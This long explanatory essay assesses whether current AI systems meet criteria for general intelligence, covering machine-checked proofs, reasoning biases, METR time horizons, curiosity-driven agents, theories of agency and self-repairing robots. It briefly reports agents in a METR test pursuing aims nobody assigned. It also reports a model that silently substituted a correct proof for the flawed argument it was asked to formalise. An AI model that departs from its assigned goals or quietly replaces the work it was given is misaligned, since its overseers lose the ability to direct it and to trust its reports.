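In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue that intelligence consists in explanation, which requires knowing what could not be the case as well as what is. "The apple will fall" is a prediction, whereas an explanation adds that it would not fall without gravity. In their view, machine learning only describes and predicts. As evidence, they claim that language models learn impossible languages, with rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones.

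Kallini and colleagues tested that claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as English with shuffled words or with grammar that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, replied that Chomsky had inspired sixty years of failed attempts to build machines that converse, and was now condemning the attempt that worked. His history is fair, but a machine could converse well without being able to explain anything. Mathematics is a better test, because proving a theorem means showing that it must be true.

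### How present models reason

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot do more for a difficult one. But it can write down intermediate results, which then become part of its input. To compare Leo's height with Zoe's, it can first write that Leo is taller than Owen and then use that. Russin and colleagues found that models did better on such problems when they wrote out their steps. 18 of the 19 models they examined also needed more text as the number of premises between the two people grew.

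Early models wrote such steps because people do so in textbooks. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to make the steps more useful. In a common version, the model makes n attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the program compares each reward with the average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

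If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets A = 0.75 and each failure gets A = −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. The model learns to check its work and abandon bad approaches more often, without being told to, because attempts that include these habits are more likely to succeed.

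The weakness of this method is that it rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning is valid, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out earns full marks.

A proof checker such as Lean removes this weakness. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step by fixed rules. Once somebody has stated the theorem in Lean, the model proposes a proof. If a step does not follow, Lean returns an error message, and the model revises the proof and resubmits it until Lean accepts it or the model runs out of time. The software that runs this loop must reject proofs that add new axioms or contain the keyword "sorry", which lets a user leave a gap to fill in later. If a proof passes, the remaining risks are a bug in the checker and a formal statement that does not mean what people think it means.

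### Results in mathematics and software

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

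OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing some 130 billion tokens. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. People asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. People also passed useful ideas between groups, and moved agents to this problem after a smaller team of agents had solved a related one. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

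The proof left open what happens without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported in November that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had settled this too, with heavy use of AI. They and Matei Coiculescu also wrote a readable proof of the same kind of breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

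OpenAI's models produced other major proofs that autumn. On October 6, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find answers even slightly better than the ones standard methods give. On October 26, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both proofs have Lean versions.

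Benchmark scores also support this conclusion. AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level math problems. This score is weaker evidence about deduction than a Lean proof, because FrontierMath checks only final answers.

Models can also prove properties of software. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could not establish this because it tries only some of the possible inputs. But these proofs do not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure.

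### Whether Lean supplies the logic

Lean is a pure form of symbolic AI, since it applies explicit rules to explicit statements. These results therefore vindicate Maruyama as far as the practical argument goes, because the most reliable reasoning systems of 2026 combine a statistical model with a symbolic checker. The combination gives a degree of certainty that the model alone does not.

Lean can reject a bad step, but in this loop the model has to think of the good ones, so Lean's role does not show that the model itself lacks logic. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents also arrived at their proof before the formalisation began. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane is an even clearer case, because human mathematicians checked it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the disproof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained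 specifically for mathematics.

Using Lean to check a long proof doesn't mean a mathematician can't reason, and the same standard should apply to models. The evidence supports giving an AGI access to a symbolic tool when certainty matters, but it doesn't show that an AGI must have a symbolic component inside it.

When Lean accepts a proof, the informal argument it was meant to translate may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression is 1 there. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted it.

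Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and derives its bound differently. They say the Lean version does not show that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem itself still stands. The polynomial example is rather favourable evidence of the model's logical competence, since the model found a valid proof where its user had not. But its answer would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether their own argument worked.

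### Earlier evidence of fragile reasoning

Two papers from Apple did much to spread the view that language models only appear to reason. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates so they could vary the names and numbers. The models' scores varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed, which suggested that the models had partly memorised the originals.

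GSM-Symbolic also tested models on math word problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced the weakest models' accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points.

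*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

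Alex Lawsen, with Claude as co-author, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. Models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs when asked to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing the moves themselves. Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, so models failed them whatever they answered. He later described the reply as a joke that went viral, but the study did make the mistake about the river crossings.

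In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of travellers. They still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs, which requires 255 moves, so output limits do not explain every failure. But requiring a flawless list of moves is a severe test of reasoning. Someone who understands the method perfectly and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a slip.

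### Whether belief and length still disturb inference

Researchers in 2026 have mostly studied a subtler weakness, in which a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, and they found it in people first. For example, the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that conclusion is true. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They also rejected many valid arguments whose conclusions they found hard to believe.

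A competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, tested AI systems on 960 arguments of this type. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the set contained valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions in equal proportions. The organisers measured the content effect (CE), which is how far believability influenced a system's answers, and scored each system by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

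A system with 95% accuracy therefore scores 95 if its content effect is zero, but only 56 if its content effect is 1. Because even a small bias lowers the score sharply, a low score in this competition doesn't necessarily mean that a system reasons badly.

Several teams countered the bias by having the model translate the argument and a program decide whether it is valid. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a model turns the sentences into logical formulas, and Prover9, a traditional theorem prover, checks whether the conclusion follows. The system in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) strips each argument down to its logical form and applies fixed rules, which greatly reduced content effects while keeping accuracy high. Because these methods can work only if the translation usually preserves the argument's form, their success suggests that the bias arises when models judge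 arguments rather than when they parse them.

It is less clear whether models can overcome the bias by thinking for longer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often kept the bias even when they wrote out their steps. One model labelled an invalid argument valid, apparently because its conclusion, that birds are not cows, is true. But the experiment limited each answer to 512 tokens, far fewer than current models use on hard problems.

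Russin and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with small networks they trained themselves. They gave the networks premises that contradicted what the networks had learned, much like telling a person that trucks are larger than windmills. When the networks had to answer at once, they mostly went by what they had learned. With enough reasoning steps, they followed the premises instead, and they needed more steps when more premises lay between the two items being compared.

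Russin and colleagues asked 40 people to draw conclusions about unfamiliar items from premises in front of them. The people made more mistakes when they had to chain more premises together, as did 15 of the 18 language models that took a similar test. For familiar comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger population, both people and models did better when the items were further apart, presumably because they did not need to reason step by step.

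People are also easily misled by irrelevant numbers. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Most combined the numbers and gave an answer. They knew how to add, but they assumed that a school problem must have an answer that uses the numbers in it, much like the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

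### What competence the evidence supports

Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says, slips included. This distinction is also useful for logic. People who make the mistakes that Evans and colleagues found can usually follow an explanation of why they are wrong, and some of them can prove theorems, so we do not conclude that people cannot reason. Applying a stricter standard to machines would be inconsistent.

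By this standard, the leading models are competent at deduction, and in some parts of mathematics they are better at it than most experts. A long proof that Lean accepts cannot be just an imitation of reasoning, because Lean rejects invalid steps even when they are plausible. However, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was not publicly available, so outsiders could not measure how often it made elementary mistakes. Agents exchanged 2.7 million messages to produce the published proof, and many of the ideas in those messages presumably failed.

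The evidence about induction is less direct, because a proof does not test whether a system can infer a rule from examples. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, and its results suggest that it can infer rules at least in small artificial worlds.

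## Autonomy: working unaided, choosing goals and having goals of one's own

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours without anyone directing each step, but people had chosen the problem and guided the search. Whether such agents are autonomous depends on whether autonomy means working unaided, choosing one's goals, or having goals that arise from keeping oneself in existence. Nearly all the measurements are of unaided work, but most arguments that AGI needs autonomy are about where goals come from.

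### How to measure unaided work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete without help by the time a skilled person would need for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then tried each task about eight times.

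Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit one agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

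The 80% horizon is shorter because an agent can only succeed more reliably on easier tasks. The curve reaches 0.8 when t = h / 4^(1/β). GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.81. At that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few very short tasks to measure reliability that high.

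A long task offers more opportunities to make a fatal mistake, which explains part of the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under this model, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, but METR found it to be 25 minutes. The rest of the gap is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised therefore needs to know which kind of task it is, as well as how long it would take a person.

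A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of work by the agent. The people METR timed also had no previous knowledge of the project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" in twenty minutes.

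### The growth of time horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

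METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences in how fast people work would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours would really be 12 or 62.

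The same proportional increase in time horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it does not explain the growth since 2025, by which time the leading models had passed 30 minutes.

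### Unaided work outside the benchmarks

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and results that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided what to research and which results to pursue.

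In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish the work its researchers give them, in a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026). Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increases do not measure ability alone.

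We can compare these results with METR's by fitting the same kind of curve to them. If we assume the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon in October is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about a quarter of an hour. These figures are very rough, but they are far below 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. But we should expect horizons to be shorter on real assignments, because these often depend on things that nobody wrote down.

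In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. People compare each result with the one a professional delivered, and an agent's score is the share of projects where its work is at least as good. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

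This is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months, though a client would still prefer the professional's work on most of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI really do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Present agents are therefore autonomous in the engineer's sense, especially when someone has described the task well. Working unaided is not in itself a sign of intelligence, since a washing machine does it too. A long time horizon is impressive because the tasks are hard, but it mostly measures the combination of skill and reliability needed to finish them and does not measure whether the agent could have decided what was worth doing.

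### Creativity and the choice of goals

Maruyama's case for autonomy depends on that decision, because it assumes that creativity requires spontaneity, the capacity to start something oneself.

But people are often creative in pursuing goals that others gave them. Pope Julius II commissioned the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel from Michelangelo, who would rather have been carving marble. Mathematicians spend years on conjectures that somebody else posed. OpenAI's agents did not choose the Navier–Stokes problem either, but they found a flow that no mathematician had given them. If finding it was creative, creativity does not require choosing the final goal.

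Working unaided does require choosing intermediate goals. An agent assigned to fix a bug may decide to reproduce the error, find out when it first appeared, and write a test for it. The agent chooses these subgoals itself and can drop any that turn out to be useless. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues that such systems have begun to form, evaluate and revise their own goals, and calls this "synthetic teleology". But the systems discussed there include AutoGPT, which divides an objective that its user typed in. Present agents routinely revise their plans for reaching such an objective, but they don't routinely decide to pursue a different one.

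Maruyama's requirement is more plausible for the creativity involved in finding good problems. Current models are noticeably worse at this than at solving problems. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions), METR (2026) judged it a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

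The training method is one likely reason for this weakness. A program can check an answer in mathematics within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. If so, the weakness comes from a shortage of feedback and does not show that machines are incapable of spontaneity.

### Rewards for curiosity

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to build a form of spontaneity into their systems. Programmers usually reward an agent for reaching a particular goal. With intrinsic motivation, they instead reward it for something about its own learning, such as encountering a surprise, and the agent has to find its own ways to earn the reward.

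Pathak and colleagues used a simple version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). After each action, a network predicts a simplified description of what the agent will see next. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r = ½ ‖predicted description − actual description‖²

An agent rewarded for encountering what it can't predict gets little reward in a familiar place, so it looks elsewhere. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with only this reward learned to get through about 30% of the first level. Nobody told it to move right or stay alive, but doing so let it see new things.

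An agent rewarded for surprise can be distracted by randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put such an agent in a maze with a television that it could switch to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it kept earning rewards by changing the channel, and it became much slower at finding its way through the maze. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions would be better, because random pictures do not become more predictable with practice.

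Language models can also set their own exercises. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained one model both to invent programming puzzles and to solve them. If the model solved a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for inventing it was 1 − s, but a puzzle it never solved earned nothing. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875, and one solved seven times earned 0.125. This training used no problems written by people, and the model got better at both programming and mathematics.

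These systems choose their goals in a limited but real sense. Their programmers decided what makes a goal attractive, and the systems then pick which corner of a maze to explore or which puzzle to write. People are in much the same position, since they don't choose the curiosity they are born with.

### What agents do without a task

Another way to look for spontaneity is to give an agent no assignment. Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), with 18 runs of six leading models. A harness gave each agent a memory and called the model repeatedly. Some agents started projects and worked on them over many cycles, some investigated their own thought processes, and others wrote about their own nature. Some models behaved the same way in every run.

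Anthropic saw something similar in 2025 when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a set topic. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, and often ended in gratitude and spiritual language.

So models keep acting when nobody gives them a goal, provided that a harness keeps the loop running. But their narrow and repetitive choices look more like habits acquired in training than like the varied projects a person might take up in their free time. Eighteen runs are also too few to establish much about what the same models would do with more time, better tools or a different opening prompt.

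In August 2026, METR reported that during a test, many of OpenAI's agents had pursued aims that nobody had assigned to them. An agent can therefore depart from its instructions without being any better at choosing worthwhile goals, which is one reason engineers may not want more of this kind of autonomy, even if it is part of general intelligence.

### Agents that maintain themselves

Many biologists and philosophers would say that none of these systems has a goal of its own, whatever it does. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that an agent must meet three conditions:

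- **Individuality:** the system itself creates the boundary between it and its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is sometimes the source of what happens between it and its environment. A bird that takes off meets this condition, while a leaf in the wind does not.
- **Normativity:** the system's actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A bacterium that swims into poison has failed in this sense, because it may die, whereas a planet cannot fail at orbiting.

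On this basis, they define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

A language-model agent arguably meets the asymmetry condition when it sends an email or runs a command. It does not meet the individuality condition, because we decide whether "the agent" means the model, the model with its harness, or the computers as well. It also fails the normativity condition, because the user or the training process determines what counts as success, and failing a task does not harm the agent.

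Jaeger uses a similar idea of agency to argue that algorithms cannot have general intelligence. The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. A goal is a system's own only if it comes from the system's own organisation, and not from outside.
3. Only an autopoietic system, one that continually produces itself, has goals that come from its own organisation. The most basic of these is to go on existing.
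4. Present AI algorithms are not autopoietic. Their instructions, objectives, data and computing environment all come from people.

It follows that present algorithms have no goals of their own, and so lack general intelligence.

Jaeger uses a cell to explain the third premise. Metabolism makes the building blocks of proteins and membranes. Proteins can fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell stays within narrow limits. The membrane and the proteins in it maintain that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves, and the folded proteins keep metabolism going. Each part constrains the others and depends on them, which biologists call organisational closure. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while by drawing in fuel and air, but it does not build the wick or anything else that channels the process.

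A closed organisation still needs energy and materials from outside. The cell has to act to get them, and in Jaeger's view this gives it a goal.

The fourth premise is true of language models. Training changes a model's parameters, but the model does not make the chips, the electricity or the program that trains it. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, and John von Neumann showed that patterns in a simulated grid can build copies of themselves. But Jaeger argues that present AI systems do not do this, and that making them larger would not change how they are organised.

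### Whether a goal from outside can be one's own

The second premise is much weaker. People did not choose to feel hungry, to enjoy company or to love their children. Natural selection produced these desires, and parents and teachers added others. If goals that came from outside could not be our own, people would have few goals of their own.

A sheepdog is an even closer parallel to an AI system. Shepherds bred dogs for centuries to herd, so the sheepdog's urge to herd comes from someone else's purpose. Yet a young collie that circles children in a park is doing what it wants, and no shepherd benefits.

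Jaeger could reply that a goal should be judged by how it works now. Evolution may have given a bacterium its tendency to seek sugar, but eating sugar keeps the bacterium alive and able to seek more. An AI agent that books a flight does nothing to keep itself in existence. This difference is real, but it changes the argument. The objection is now that the AI agent's goal does not help maintain the agent, rather than that the goal came from outside.

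That version also has difficulties, because many human goals do not help to maintain us either. People climb dangerous mountains, go on hunger strike and give their lives for strangers. Jaeger describes suicide as a rare exception that requires overcoming an innate drive to survive, and explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species. A hunger striker's demand for political reform may benefit neither group, but reform is as much the striker's own goal as eating would be.

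Jaeger could say instead that only a creature with a basic drive to survive can acquire other goals. This may be true, but it is a claim about how goals develop, and it needs evidence from systems that lack the drive. The curious agent in the maze is a small piece of evidence against it. The agent had no need to stay alive, yet it explored persistently and changed direction when something became familiar. Jaeger would not call this having a goal, but the reason cannot just be that the agent is not alive, because the argument was supposed to show that only living things can have goals.

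The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a different standard. He argued in 1971 that a desire is fully a person's own when the person wants to be moved by it. A reluctant addict craves a drug but does not want to be moved by the craving. On this view, neither the origin of a desire nor its contribution to survival determines whether it is the person's own. A language model can output the claim that it endorses its goals, but it learned from text how people talk about theirs, so the claim alone is poor evidence that anything in the model corresponds to endorsement.

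### From agency to intelligence

Even if Jaeger is right that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, the argument still depends on the first premise, that general intelligence includes setting such goals. Jaeger takes this premise from Roitblat's list, so it is a definitional claim. Someone who defines general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve can accept everything Jaeger writes about bacteria and still reject the conclusion about AGI.

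Agency in Jaeger's sense is not enough for general intelligence, since bacteria have it. To show that it is necessary, one would have to name an intelligent task that a system cannot do without it. Jaeger's best candidate is deciding what is relevant. A creature with needs can ignore most of the world's endless facts, because only a few affect its survival.

A goal helps to determine what is relevant, but it need not be one's own. A lawyer with no personal interest in a client's boundary dispute can still tell which documents matter. An agent asked to repair a program usually reads the error messages and ignores the colour of the website. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents often fail when the task is less clear, and people who have worked somewhere for years have a better sense than agents do of what their colleagues would want. That is a reason to give agents more context or better training,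 but it is not obvious that giving them a need to survive would help.

Engineers could make an agent's existence depend on its actions, for example by having it pay for its computing with money it earns and deleting it when the money runs out. Earning money would then help to sustain the agent, as finding food helps to sustain an animal. The agent would still not be autopoietic, because it would rent its parts instead of producing them. It might also be no better at mathematics or at choosing research problems than the same model would be if a company paid for its computing. The existence of present agents generally does not depend on their actions even in this way. They work unaided on many tasks and choose goals within limits that people set, but they do not have goals that arise from maintaining themselves.

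## Resilience: withstanding, recovering from and adapting to failure

The longer an agent works without supervision, the more often it will run into missing files, broken websites and its own mistakes. Whether it finishes the job depends largely on its resilience. Maruyama uses the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of resilience as the ability to "resist, tolerate, absorb, recover from, prepare for, or adapt to" a harmful event.

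This definition covers at least three abilities. A bridge that stays up in a gale has resisted a disturbance. A typist who notices a misspelling and corrects it has recovered from an error. Someone who loses a hand and learns to tie their shoelaces with the other has adapted to a lasting change. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. The bridge can withstand strong winds, for example, but if one of its cables snaps, engineers have to replace it.

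In Maruyama's view, recovery without outside help requires self-organisation, as when the cells around a cut divide and rearrange themselves to close it. But machines can recover from failures that an engineer foresaw without reorganising themselves, so self-organisation matters most for failures that nobody planned for. An airliner, for example, can keep flying after one engine fails, and a computer that keeps three copies of a file can find and replace a corrupted copy by comparing it with the other two.

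### Two robots that adapted to injury

Engineers usually prepare a robot for damage by giving it sensors for certain faults and a plan for each fault. This is impractical for complex robots, which can break in too many ways. Two experiments showed how a robot could cope with damage without such plans.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a four-legged robot that works out the shape of its own body. Its program knew what parts the robot had but not how they fitted together. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* outlines the method, which runs roughly as follows:

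1. The robot makes a random movement and records how far its body tilts in two directions.
2. The program generates a set of simulated bodies that would have tilted in about the same way.
3. The program finds the movement on which the simulated bodies' predictions disagree most, and the robot performs it.
4. The program discards the simulated bodies that predicted the tilt badly, makes variations of the better ones, and returns to step 3.

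The third step saves a lot of effort. If two simulated bodies differ only in where one leg attaches, a movement that would tilt both equally cannot show which is right. For the same reason, a scientist choosing between two theories looks for an experiment for which they predict different results.

After 16 movements, the program used its best model to find a way of walking in simulation, and the robot walked that way. When the researchers removed part of one leg, the tilt readings no longer matched the model. The program revised the model to include a shorter leg and found a new gait. Recovery took few movements but a lot of computing, since the program had to test many thousands of simulated bodies, and it did not always find the right one. Peter Weiss reported in *Science News* that Lipson suggested the robot might help scientists find out whether people and animals also use abstract models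 of their bodies.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a way for a robot to adapt to damage without diagnosing it. *Nature* published the paper the following year. Before any damage occurs, a program simulates an intact six-legged robot and searches for as many different ways of walking as it can find. It groups these gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, and keeps the fastest in each group. About two weeks of computing produced a map of some 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

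When the robot is damaged, it tries the most promising gait and measures its speed. The program then updates its predictions for all the other gaits, using a technique that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) identifies as Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. If we ignore measurement error, the update after the first trial is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait tried)

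where k runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for gaits that resemble the one the robot tried.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on a broken leg, but the robot walks at only 0.05. The shortfall is 0.25, so the prediction for a similar gait with k = 0.8 falls by 0.20, while the prediction for a different gait with k = 0 stays the same. The robot soon stops trying gaits that rely on the broken leg, although the program never identifies which leg is broken. The search ends when the robot has found a gait nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction.

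The robot adapted in less than two minutes. Its standard gait moved it at 0.24 metres per second when it was intact, but only about 0.04 after damage such as the loss of a leg. The gaits it chose after damage typically exceeded 0.15. Much of this resilience comes from the two weeks of simulation beforehand, which the two minutes do not include. The robot can also only choose from gaits that the program found for an intact body, a limit that self-modelling does not have.

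These robots adapted to damage that nobody had described to them, which most machines cannot do, but neither could do much besides walk. This kind of resilience is therefore not enough for general intelligence.

### Machines that can come to harm

Both robots tried to walk because their programmers rewarded walking. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots should instead have bodies that they need to look after. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) quotes their plan to start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" rather than with armour or more computing power. The robot would be made of soft materials and would have to keep its body within a narrow range of safe states, as we have to keep our body temperature near 37 degrees. Biologists call this self-regulation homeostasis.

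On this view, a machine that can come to harm has a reason to care what happens. Harrison and colleagues agree, and argue that meaning and agency depend on this risk of harm. Their argument is close to Jaeger's view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, but unlike Jaeger, they think engineers could build such a system from non-living materials.

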